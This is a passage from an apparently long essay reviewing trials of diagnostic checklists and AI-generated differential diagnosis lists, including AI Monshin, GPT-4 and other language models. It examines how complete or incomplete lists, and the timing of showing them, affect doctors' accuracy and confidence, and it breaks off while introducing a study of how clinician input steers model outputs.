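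The correct diagnosis received an average rating of 5.26 when it was presented alone and 5.56 when it was one of five, although LeBlanc had expected the alternatives to lower its rating. The difference between the groups was not significant, but a test of the direction of change across the 16 cases found a significant rise. The students who generated their own alternatives also gave the correct diagnosis an average rating of 5.56.

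This is weaker evidence against support theory than it looks. LeBlanc had not told the students that the diagnoses were mutually exclusive, and ratings from 1 to 7 don't have to add up to a fixed total. A student could rate gastric ulcers as quite likely without lowering the rating for stomach cancer. The photographs also gave the students more information than Redelmeier's brief cases did, so they could rule out some of the alternatives at a glance.

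LeBlanc therefore ran a second experiment in which percentages had to total 100% and "something else" was an explicit option. The participants were 52 psychology undergraduates, who saw general knowledge questions with either one suggested answer or three. Adding two plausible answers lowered the first answer's judged probability by an average of 17 percentage points, from a starting value of 56%. Adding two unlikely answers lowered it by 8 points, and adding two irrelevant ones lowered it by 5. The drop was smaller when the first answer had a larger lead.

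LeBlanc concluded that weak alternatives raise the judged probability of a sufficiently dominant answer. In this comparison, the increase appears only at the far end of a fitted line, where the leading answer is about 74 points ahead of the next one. But students who answered some of the questions twice, first with one suggestion and later with three, rated the leading answer about 5 points higher on average when the extra suggestions were unrelated. The safer conclusion is that implausible alternatives do little to reduce confidence in the leading answer and may occasionally increase it.

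Besides how students weighed the evidence, the thesis measured how much of it they noticed. Before rating the diagnoses, students wrote down the clinically important signs in each photograph. Those given the single correct diagnosis listed 59% of the visible signs of the disease, compared with 44% in a group given no history and no diagnosis. Students given five suggestions listed 50%, which was not significantly different from 59%. No group was more likely than the others to list typical signs of the disease that weren't visible in the photograph. So a named diagnosis can gain support because people look for the evidence and find it. However, LeBlanc never suggested a wrong diagnosis on its own, so the experiment can't show whether students would have found just as much evidence for one.

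### Two predictions for an AI list

Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare a diagnosis with specific alternatives instead of an undefined remainder, which they thought might reduce overconfidence. An AI list does much of this automatically, so under support theory it should weaken a doctor's fixation on a single diagnosis. The effect should be largest when the alternatives are plausible and the doctor hadn't thought of them, and small when the evidence for the leading diagnosis is already overwhelming. It might vanish or reverse when the alternatives are implausible.

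The theory also predicts that doctors will neglect whatever the list leaves off. Students given a fault tree with branches removed moved only 16% to 28% of the removed branches' probability to "all other problems", and mechanics moved about 41%. The shift was this small even though the page included a line for other problems and a warning that the categories were probably incomplete, both of which most AI lists lack.

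Both effects can happen to the same doctor at once. If the list for the man with chest pain names chest wall syndrome, coronary disease, reflux and pneumonia but not pulmonary embolism, the embolism becomes part of "something else". The support for "something else" might then be 25, instead of the 35 that the embolism and the remaining diseases had in total when the embolism was named. Total support is 120, so coronary disease gets 25%, down from 30% on the list of two, and the doctor is less fixed on the heart. But pulmonary embolism and the remaining diseases together get only 20.8%, when they would have had 26.9% with the embolism on the list.

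Some of that reduction may be justified, because a disease is less likely if a good program leaves it off the list. How much depends on how often the program's lists omit the correct diagnosis. On the 70 difficult cases described earlier, Llama 3.1's lists omitted the final diagnosis 30% of the time. A doctor who has only that model's list for a similar case should therefore assign a probability of about 30% to diagnoses not on it.

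## Lists that leave out the correct diagnosis

If people underestimate whatever a list omits, as they did with the pruned fault trees, doctors who read a list without the correct diagnosis should miss it more often than doctors who read no list. Two experiments from 2021 tested this by fixing in advance which patients' lists would include the correct diagnosis. One gave medical students an ordinary checklist, and the other gave doctors an AI list.

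### A checklist for breathlessness

For *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues recruited 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients on a computer, all short of breath and played by the same actor. After a 30-second video, the student could order any of 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or an electrocardiogram, and had to interpret the results before typing in a diagnosis.

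The control group of 30 students had no further instructions. Another 31 students also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them at the end. The remaining 29 did the same but also received an alphabetical checklist of 17 diagnoses. Each student's checklist contained the correct diagnoses for only three of the six patients, either patients 1 to 3 or patients 4 to 6, depending on the version. The researchers warned these students that the checklist might not contain the correct diagnosis.

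| | Control | Writing task only | Checklist without the answer | Checklist with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Correct diagnosis on the student's own written list | | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Tests ordered (of 30) | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| Time per patient (minutes) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 72.8 |

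The complete checklist raised accuracy by 23 percentage points over the control group, after adjustment for the difficulty of each case (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). This is partly because it's easier to recognise a diagnosis in a list of 17 than to think of it unprompted.

The incomplete checklist did not help, and it may have done harm. Accuracy was 43%, against 49% in the control group, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.602). After adjustment for difficulty, the difference shrank to 3 points, with a confidence interval from 15 points worse to 9 points better. So the experiment makes a loss of more than about 15 points unlikely, but it can't distinguish a loss of 10 points from no loss. A 10-point loss would mean one more wrong diagnosis for every ten patients whose disease was missing from the list. Kämmer and colleagues had planned the sample to detect a large effect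 (0.8 standard deviations), and only 87 of the students' diagnoses came with an incomplete checklist.

The students who had only the writing task are a better comparison than the control group for estimating the effect of the incomplete checklist, because the students with a checklist also had the writing task. The writing-only group was right 53% of the time, 10 points more often than the group with an incomplete checklist, or 7 points after the adjustment. This difference is no more certain than the one between the incomplete-checklist and control groups.

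Students with an incomplete checklist included the correct diagnosis in their own written lists for 66% of patients, almost as often as students who wrote lists without a checklist (69%), so the checklist did not stop them from thinking of it. But they seem to have chosen it less often once they had thought of it. If every correct final diagnosis was also on the student's written list, students with an incomplete checklist chose it in about 65% of the cases where they had written it down, compared with 77% for those without a checklist. This would be expected if the diseases on the checklist drew support away from an unlisted one, but with so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

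The checklist did not change how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were. Students with a checklist took longer, and those with the incomplete version took the longest, about 80 seconds more per patient than the control group. Some of them may have spent that time going through the 17 entries and finding that none fitted.

After adjustment, students whose checklist lacked the correct diagnosis were 10 points more confident than the control group (95% confidence interval 3 to 17) but no more accurate. The writing task alone was associated with a rise of about 6 points, which was not statistically significant, so the checklist itself may account for less than half of the increase. Still, these figures don't suggest that reading 17 alternatives made students more cautious about the diagnosis they chose.

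This checklist was the same for all six patients, so the students could learn almost nothing about a particular patient from which diseases it left out. An AI list is written for one patient and puts the most likely diseases first, so a doctor has more reason to discount a disease that is missing from it.

### An AI list that was right half the time

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses at a Japanese university hospital in January 2021. The software, AI Monshin, predates the language models that doctors use now. A patient in the waiting room answers about 20 questions on a tablet, and the doctor receives a written history and a ranked list of ten diagnoses. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic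 Decision Support Systems*, a later paper on teaching doctors when to trust the software, reports that more than 1,400 Japanese medical facilities use it.

The participants were 22 physicians: five interns, eight residents and nine attending physicians, who had finished their specialist training. They read 16 vignettes that the software had written about real patients, all of whom were admitted to hospital within a day of their visit. The vignettes contained only the history and vital signs. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw the list of ten. The researchers had picked the vignettes so that the list included the confirmed diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight. Physicians had two minutes per vignette to write up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

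Overall, physicians who saw the list were correct in 57.4% of answers, almost the same as the 56.3% for those who did not see it (95% confidence interval for the difference −9.8 to 12.1 percentage points). These results combine an apparent gain when the list included the correct diagnosis with an apparent loss when it did not.

| | With the AI list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers that included the correct diagnosis** | | |
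| Complete lists | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Incomplete lists | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| **Written diagnoses that matched an entry on the AI list** | | |
| Complete lists | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Incomplete lists | 56.1% | 39.9% |
| All vignettes | 70.2% | 55.1% |

Neither the gain of about 11 points (P = 0.10) nor the loss of 8 points (P = 0.34) was statistically significant. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the loss from 22 points worse to 6 points better. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats each physician's eight answers as if they came from eight different people. The two experiments agree on the direction of the effect, but neither can show that it is real.

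The gains and losses give a rough idea of how often a list must be complete to do more good than harm. If a complete list raises accuracy by g points and an incomplete one lowers it by h points, the two effects cancel out when the share of complete lists is h / (g + h). That share is 3 / 26, or about 12%, with the adjusted figures from Berlin, and a little over 40% with the Japanese figures. Llama 3.1 included the diagnosis in 70% of its lists for difficult cases, which is well above both. These thresholds are uncertain, and they count every missed diagnosis as equally bad. A list could raise accuracy and still do more harm than good if it often helps clinicians diagnose harmless conditions but occasionally leads them to miss a pulmonary embolism.

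The vignettes with incomplete lists were also much harder. Physicians who saw no list were correct in 72.7% of answers on vignettes where the software had found the diagnosis and 38.6% where it had not, so the lists did not cause this 34-point gap. Harada and colleagues report that a correct AI list had the "greatest positive effect" on accuracy, with an adjusted odds ratio of 7.68, but their calculation included physicians who had no list, so most of that ratio must reflect the difficulty of the cases. Any study that compares complete with incomplete lists has the same problem unless unaided physicians also diagnose the same cases.

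### What the list displaced

The bottom half of the table comes from a second analysis of the same trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021). Harada's team compared every diagnosis the physicians wrote with the AI list. The researchers had not planned this outcome before the trial, but the differences are large. Among physicians who saw the list, 70.2% of diagnoses matched an entry, compared with 55.1% among those who did not (95% confidence interval for the difference 8.9 to 21.4 points).

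Of the diagnoses physicians made with the list, 70% matched it, compared with more than half of those made without it. The list's influence is the 15-point difference. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, 56.1% of diagnoses made with it matched one of its wrong suggestions, compared with 39.9% of those made without it, a difference of 16 points.

Combining the two papers gives a plausible explanation for the lost accuracy, which is that physicians who saw the list wrote fewer diagnoses of their own because its suggestions took up more of the three spaces. In the eight vignettes with incomplete lists, the software had not suggested the correct diagnosis. Physicians without the list wrote 149 diagnoses that were not on it, of which 34 (23%) were correct. Physicians with the list wrote 107, of which 27 (25%) were correct, so they were no worse at choosing diagnoses of their own.

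Some of this displacement was automatic because the answer sheet had only three spaces, and a sheet with ten would have had room for both. But the limit reflects clinical practice, where a doctor can only investigate a few possibilities at once, usually about three according to Harada's team.

The list also affected physicians' second and third choices more than the diagnosis they ranked as most likely. Matches rose by 10 points for the first choice and by about 18 and 19 points for the second and third. Many physicians seem to have kept their own leading diagnosis and used the list to fill in the rest.

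### Commission errors, seniority and trust

Harada and colleagues also counted errors, using narrower definitions than usual. They recorded a commission error only if every diagnosis a physician wrote was an incorrect one from the AI list, which happened in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%). A physician who copied two wrong suggestions and added a wrong idea of their own did not count, so the rate understates how often physicians adopted wrong suggestions. But it also includes physicians who would have written the same diagnoses without the list, and the first paper gives no comparable rate for the group without one.

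Omission errors occurred in 14 of the 88 answers where the list was complete (15.9%). Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses about 27% of the time, so the list seems to have reduced the number of misses. An "omission error" is therefore not necessarily caused by the software.

Interns made commission errors in 25.0% of answers, residents in 12.5% and attending physicians in 9.4% (P = 0.06). The rate was 19.8% among physicians who said they trusted the AI and 8.8% among those who did not (P = 0.07). When the researchers analysed sex, experience and trust together, experience still made a clear difference but trust did not. That analysis included only 11 physicians, three of them interns, so it can't reliably separate the effect of trust from that of inexperience.

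The matching diagnoses are better evidence, because they come with a control group.

| | With the AI list | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 79.3% | 52.5% | 26.8 |
| Residents | 69.9% | 54.6% | 15.3 |
| Attending physicians | 63.7% | 56.4% | 7.3 |
| Trusted the AI | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23.0 |
| Did not trust the AI | 60.8% | 55.2% | 5.6 |

When they did not see the list, physicians who trusted the AI and those who did not gave diagnoses that matched it equally often. The groups differed only when they saw the list, so the difference was not simply due to their thinking of different diseases. Seeing the list made no statistically significant difference for attending physicians or for those who did not trust the AI.

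Seniority may matter partly because the interns and the more senior physicians looked at the list at different points. Most of the interns said they looked at it soon after reading the vignette and then came up with diagnoses. Most of the residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses first and then checked the list.

### Patients in an outpatient clinic

The same group (Kawamura, Harada and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the records of 146 patients at a community hospital in Nagano in *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*. The patients had all used this software, AI Monshin, before an outpatient visit between July 2019 and June 2020 and had an unplanned admission within 14 days of that visit. At least two reviewers judged from the notes of the first visit whether the doctor had made a diagnostic error.

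Errors were found in 16 patients, or 11.0% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.2%). The hospital confirmed a final diagnosis for 138 patients, and the AI list had included it for half of them. The error rate was 7.2% (5 of 69) when the list included the final diagnosis and 15.9% (11 of 69) when it did not (P = 0.18).

The difference in difficulty could explain all of the doubling in the error rate, although the doubling looks like the harm that support theory predicts. In the vignette trial, which drew its cases from the same hospital, unaided physicians also did far worse on the cases that the software had missed. The study that found the doubling also had no group of patients whose doctors worked without the software. Kawamura and colleagues point out that earlier studies of similar patients found error rates of 13.7% and 20.9%, but those patients went to other hospitals and different reviewers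 judged the errors.

The doctor's wrong diagnosis was on the list in only three of the 11 errors where the list omitted the correct one. A 76-year-old man with abdominal pain had an inflamed gallbladder, and the doctor diagnosed acid reflux, which the software had ranked fourth. A 66-year-old man had an obstructed bowel, and the doctor diagnosed constipation, also ranked fourth. A 77-year-old woman with palpitations had a pulmonary embolism, and the doctor diagnosed heart failure, ranked tenth. A tenth-ranked suggestion probably did little to persuade the doctor of such a common diagnosis.

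In the other eight cases, the doctor had no diagnosis or made a wrong one that the software had not suggested, such as an ordinary cold, so those errors can't be commission errors. Kawamura and colleagues count four commission errors, but the fourth patient's list also included the correct diagnosis, ranked first. Reviewers most often blamed a failure to order the right tests (13 of the 16 cases) and problems in putting the information together (10 cases). An incomplete list may contribute to both by giving the doctor no reason to look further, but medical records can't show whether it did.

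### A match is not a probability

Both Japanese studies recorded which diagnoses doctors named, but not how likely the doctors thought each one was. The trial therefore shows that an AI list changes which diagnoses doctors name, but not that doctors overestimate the probability of the diagnoses on the list.

The diagnoses a doctor writes down and the probabilities the doctor assigns to them can change independently. Suppose the doctor of the man with chest pain would have written coronary disease, chest wall syndrome and reflux. The doctor then sees pneumonia on an AI list and raises its probability from 3% to 5%. Pneumonia now replaces reflux, at 4%, on the answer sheet, although the doctor's beliefs have barely changed. If the list instead puts coronary disease first and the doctor's estimate for it jumps from 35% to 70%, the answer sheet stays the same, because coronary disease was already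 at the top.

In the trial, about 30% of the diagnoses written by physicians with the AI list were not on it, while the correct diagnosis was missing from half of the lists. This doesn't mean that the physicians gave unlisted diseases a 30% probability when they should have given them 50%, because the share of written diagnoses that were unlisted doesn't measure how likely the physicians thought they were. A physician who wrote two listed diseases and one unlisted one may have been almost certain of the unlisted one, or may have added it to fill the space. Physicians also had nowhere to record the chance that the answer was none of the three.

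The confidence ratings from Berlin are closer to a probability. Confidence rose with an incomplete checklist but accuracy did not, which suggests overconfidence. But students rated their confidence only in the diagnosis they chose, so the ratings can't show how much they lowered their estimates for the diseases left off the checklist.

### Incomplete lists from language models

In most of the closely related studies from 2025 and 2026, doctors read whatever a language model produced, and the researchers later sorted the cases by whether the model had been right. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), six radiology residents worked on difficult brain scans with a search tool that ran on GPT-4. The residents were right in 60 of 73 readings (82%) when the tool's responses included the correct diagnosis,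 but in only 10 of 40 (25%) when the responses left it out.

Those figures don't isolate the effect of an incomplete list. Some of the gap must come from harder scans. The residents also wrote the prompts, so their mistakes could have caused the tool to miss the answer. Kim and colleagues found inaccurate descriptions of the case in 9.2% of the readings. A resident who misdescribes a lesion is likely to get a poor list and would probably have got the diagnosis wrong even without it. AI Monshin avoids this problem because it questions the patient before the doctor is involved.

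The nearest successor to Harada's trial is a Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in spring 2025. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor saw a list of diagnoses that an assistant running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini updated live. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor did not see its list. The researchers could therefore count how often unaided doctors made the same mistake as the software, which most studies cannot do.

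When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations with the list visible (56.9%) and in 19 of 47 with it hidden (40.4%). After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = 0.09). The percentages are almost the same as the 56.1% and 39.9% from Japan, but this is partly a coincidence because the Japanese study counted all three diagnoses rather than only the first. The correct diagnosis may also have appeared lower on the list, so a wrong leading suggestion does not mean that the list left it out. Still, a newer and very different system had an effect of similar size, and again about two-thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened without the list.

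Overall, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's final three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant's list and 62.3% without it. The gain was concentrated in the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter doctors did about 8 points worse with the list. That drop could come partly from how Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case, which was one that their unaided doctors had solved. Some of those doctors will have been lucky, which makes the unaided group look better on "easy" cases and worse on "hard" ones, so the drop doesn't by itself show that wrong suggestions make doctors miss easy diagnoses. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

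Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each, before and after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1. The list improved accuracy among less experienced physicians but not significantly among specialists. When the model had missed the disease, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the list didn't include the correct diagnosis. The declines are more worrying, but the study had no group that reconsidered the same cases without the list, so some of them may be ordinary changes of mind.

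Incomplete or wrong advice did very little damage in a French-led trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians answered difficult kidney cases, then saw suggestions from GPT-5. Of 69 answers that were correct at first, only one became incorrect after a wrong suggestion. If clinicians saw correct suggestions for some of those 69, the risk from a wrong one was higher than 1 in 69. The clinicians who gave these answers had also already named the right disease, and an incomplete list is presumably most dangerous to a doctor who has not thought of it yet.

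Other recent studies give only an overall result. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2026) gave five radiologists a list of three diagnoses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each of 127 brain tumours. The lists included the correct diagnosis for 85.0% of the tumours. The share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the reader's top three rose from 62.5% to 81.1% for trainees and from 80.7% to 90.2% for board-certified radiologists. Because the board-certified radiologists exceeded the model's 85.0%, they must have kept the correct diagnosis in at least some cases where the list lacked it. Song and colleagues don't report separate results for the roughly 19 tumours whose lists lacked the correct diagnosis, so the effect of those lists on trainees is unclear.

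Incomplete lists are also becoming scarce in experiments that rely on the model's own mistakes. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 40 rare diseases, and three of the models each gave the correct leading diagnosis for 36 of them. The researchers then showed 42 orthopaedic physicians the output of one of those three, a leading diagnosis and five alternatives, with a warning that it might be incomplete or incorrect. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. At most four of the 40 lists lacked the correct diagnosis, too few to measure the effect of omitting it. To get enough incomplete lists from a model this accurate, researchers would have to remove the correct diagnosis on purpose, as Kämmer's team did with its two checklists.

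## Seeing the list before or after forming a diagnosis

Harada's trial can't show whether the timing of an AI list matters, because the physicians who mostly looked at it first were also the least experienced. Other researchers have controlled the order themselves. Seeing the list first can remind doctors of diseases to ask about while the patient is still in the room. If they see it after forming a diagnosis, they can compare it with their own opinion, but by then they may be unwilling to change their minds.

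### A list at the start of the consultation

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues asked 297 GPs in England to diagnose nine computer-simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The GPs read a short introduction with the patient's age, sex, risk factors, medical history and main complaint. They then asked for whatever else they wanted to know, and a researcher on the phone picked the answers from a script. In every case, a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For example, the patient with ovarian cancer could easily seem to have irritable bowel syndrome.

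A control group worked without a list. The early-list group saw a list of possible diagnoses straight after the introduction, for at least 20 seconds, and could bring it back at any time. The late-list group first gave a diagnosis and a management plan. They then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answer. The researchers based the lists on DXplain's output for the introduction alone. The early lists averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the correct one.

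| | No list | Early list | Late list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 69% | 65% |
| 95% confidence interval | 60% to 67% | 66% to 73% | 62% to 70% |
| Odds ratio compared with no list | | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The six-point gain from the early list means one more correct diagnosis for about every 17 patients, although the confidence interval runs from 9 to 146. Kostopoulou and colleagues also report a larger effect, one more for every 7 patients, but the figure of 17 is safer. The figure of 7 comes from a model that lets the list's effect vary with the difficulty of the case and the GP's experience, and the main coefficient in such a model normally describes one reference type of case and doctor, not the average.

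The early list did not make GPs ask more questions or take longer. The late list had little chance to help, because GPs who had already given a diagnosis rarely changed it. But the trial compared each list only with no list, and the confidence intervals for the early and late lists overlap. The trial is therefore good evidence that an early list is better than no list, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a late one.

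Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, repeated the experiment in Greek with 150 family physicians. The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.31), and physicians given the late list again rarely changed their minds. The pooled odds ratio for the early list in the two countries was 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67), which would raise accuracy from 63% to about 70%.

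The group then built the early list into the electronic record system that many British GPs use. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 GPs saw six patients, played by actors, while using their usual record system. On a later day they saw six others with the new software, which displayed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses as soon as the GP typed in the main complaint.

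| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working diagnosis | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among all those recorded | 58.8% | 67.6% |
| Appropriate management | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Certainty (0 to 10) | 7.61 | 8.01 |
| Tests ordered | 2.51 | 2.83 |
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 13.7 | 14.4 |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in tests and consultation length. The odds ratio for the working diagnosis was 1.41 (1.13 to 1.77), almost the same as the pooled figure from the online trials.

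The GPs always used the software second, so practice may have helped them. Kostopoulou and colleagues checked whether GPs improved from one patient to the next within a session, found no significant trend and concluded that the software alone was responsible. That conclusion is too strong, because in the session without the list the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10% with each patient (95% confidence interval from a 6% fall to a 28% rise). Over six patients, a 10% rise compounds to 77%, which is more than the effect they credited to the software. The agreement with the two randomised trials is a better reason to believe the result.

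The online trials also favored early lists, because the correct diagnosis was always on the list. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021) suggests what can happen when physicians start with a wrong diagnosis. In a simulator, 20 of 21 physicians in the control group (95%) reached the correct final diagnosis, compared with 15 of the 23 (65%) who began with a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. Six of those 23 still gave pulmonary embolism as their final diagnosis. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference was already large, and early stopping tends to exaggerate effects. A single wrong diagnosis also probably influences physicians more than one wrong entry in a list of 17.

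### Why an early list might help

Kostopoulou and colleagues did not know how their list worked, but thought it might interrupt intuitive thinking and make GPs more cautious, much as replacing "other causes" with named diseases should make a first diagnosis seem less likely. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three online experiments with family doctors in England.

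The doctors read a short description of a patient, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty in it from 0 to 10. Those in the list conditions then saw a list of suggested diagnoses, and all the doctors could then learn more about the patient. The list therefore came after the doctor's first diagnosis but before most of the evidence. In the earlier trials, GPs who got an early list did not have to give a diagnosis before seeing it.

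In the first experiment, 194 doctors each judged two patients, one with a list of 18 or 23 diagnoses and one without. After doctors received later, ambiguous information, their certainty in their first diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 points without it. The researchers expected a larger fall with the list, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.154). Doctors changed their diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with the list and 46.9% without it, a difference that was also not significant.

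The list significantly reduced doctors' certainty about the breathless patient, but not about the patient with chest pain. Doctors who had the list with their first patient became less certain overall than those who had it with their second. Having the list first may have made doctors more careful with the next patient too, which would hide some of its effect. Some doctors complained that the list was long, distracting and confusing.

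The second experiment, with 248 doctors, used a shorter list of 12. Doctors could request up to seven further findings, such as a normal resting electrocardiogram, and rated how strongly each one supported their diagnosis. The researchers had chosen findings that were close to uninformative, yet the average rating was 5.82 out of 10 with the list and 5.46 without it. The adjusted difference of 0.37 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.66) was statistically significant and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Doctors with the list also requested slightly more findings (4.37 against 4.16) and changed their diagnosis less often (15% against 19%), but neither difference was statistically significant. Doctors always saw the list with the second patient, so growing familiarity with the task could partly explain the higher ratings.

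Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that doctors were using the list to confirm their first diagnosis, since most of them would have found it there. For the third experiment, they recruited another 248 doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. They compared the results with those of the second experiment, keeping only doctors whose first diagnosis had been the most likely one.

| | No list | List with the doctor's own diagnosis | List without it |
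|---|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 200 | 191 | 190 |
| Findings requested (of 7) | 4.12 | 4.38 | 4.42 |
| Rated support for own diagnosis (0 to 10) | 5.50 | 5.90 | 5.57 |
| Change in certainty | +0.27 | +0.51 | +0.29 |
| Changed diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

The only significant difference between the two lists was in the last row (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 4.03). Doctors who saw their own diagnosis on the list also tended to grow more certain (P = 0.12) and to rate the findings as more supportive (P = 0.23). The researchers also describe a tendency to search less, but the difference was 0.04 of a finding (P = 0.76), and both groups with a list searched slightly more than doctors without one. Even the significant result needs to be replicated, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning doctors to a list. The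 doctors in the third experiment also saw one patient instead of two.

A doctor who finds their own diagnosis on a list has only slight reason to feel surer of it, and less reason the longer the list is. Suppose the doctor is 60% sure, and a list of 12 would include the diagnosis 95% of the time if it were correct and 80% of the time if it were plausible but wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19, so the doctor should move from 60% to 64%.

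In the consultations with actors, GPs were both more accurate and more certain with the list, which doesn't support the idea that an early list works by making doctors doubt themselves. Kourtidis and colleagues mention a later analysis of the notes from those consultations. It found that GPs without the list mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis, whereas those using it also recorded observations relevant to other diseases. The list may therefore help mainly by giving doctors more to ask about.

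That would explain why the online experiments found so little, because seven uninformative findings can't lead anyone to a better diagnosis. The GPs in the first English trial asked an average of 19 questions per case. But the notes are imperfect evidence of what the GPs were thinking, because the software required them to enter symptoms as they went along. They recorded about 12 symptoms per patient with the software and fewer than two without it.

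### A language model as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using GPT-4 with a long custom prompt. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, took part between December 2024 and January 2025. The vignettes and marking scheme came from a 2024 trial by Goh's team, in which access to the ordinary GPT-4 chatbot had not significantly improved physicians' scores.

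The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each vignette into the system and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first wrote their answers using conventional resources such as Google or UpToDate, a medical reference site. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. Both groups could also see a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it.

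Two physicians marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence on each, the final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The results are therefore scores for whole written answers, not the share of patients whom physicians diagnosed correctly.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
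| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians scored significantly better with AI in either order than with conventional resources. The three-point gap between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10. The AI-first group scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which they call clinically actionable decisions. This was one of several secondary outcomes, so the result is promising but not settled.

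The scores for conventional resources come from the AI-second group's first answers, so each answer can be compared with the same physician's answer after seeing the model's response. The score for actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), and all but one of those drops were a single point out of four. A few physicians might have changed their answers on a second look even without AI. The AI-first group's changes can't be counted, because those physicians didn't write down what they thought before reading the model's answer. They may have abandoned correct ideas just as often, or more often.

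### When the model copies the doctor

Asking physicians for their diagnoses first keeps those diagnoses independent of the model, but they can still influence the model's list. The list depends on what the user types in, which in the AI-second group included the physician's diagnoses. The prompt included an instruction to analyse the case independently before considering them, but this did not work reliably.

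To measure the problem, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group, drawn from the same two vignettes, and checked how often the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases in the AI-second group, where the model had already been given those diagnoses, and in 3% in the AI-first group, where it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers thought of this check only after reading the transcripts, and they used another model to judge which diagnoses matched, but a difference of 14 cases to one is very unlikely to be chance.

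A list of five that repeats the doctor's three diagnoses has room for only two new ones. The repetition also looks like agreement, which could reinforce a wrong diagnosis if doctors become less willing to change a diagnosis they find on a list, as the third experiment by Kourtidis and colleagues suggests. In the Bayesian example above, a model that repeats whatever the doctor types has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the doctor's probability should stay at 60%.

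An overlapping team, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), studied the effect across many more models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. Each model produced a differential from the case alone, then another after reading a clinician's reasoning and being told to do its own analysis. In one version, the clinician was an expert whose differential included the correct diagnosis. In another, the clinician's differential left it out.

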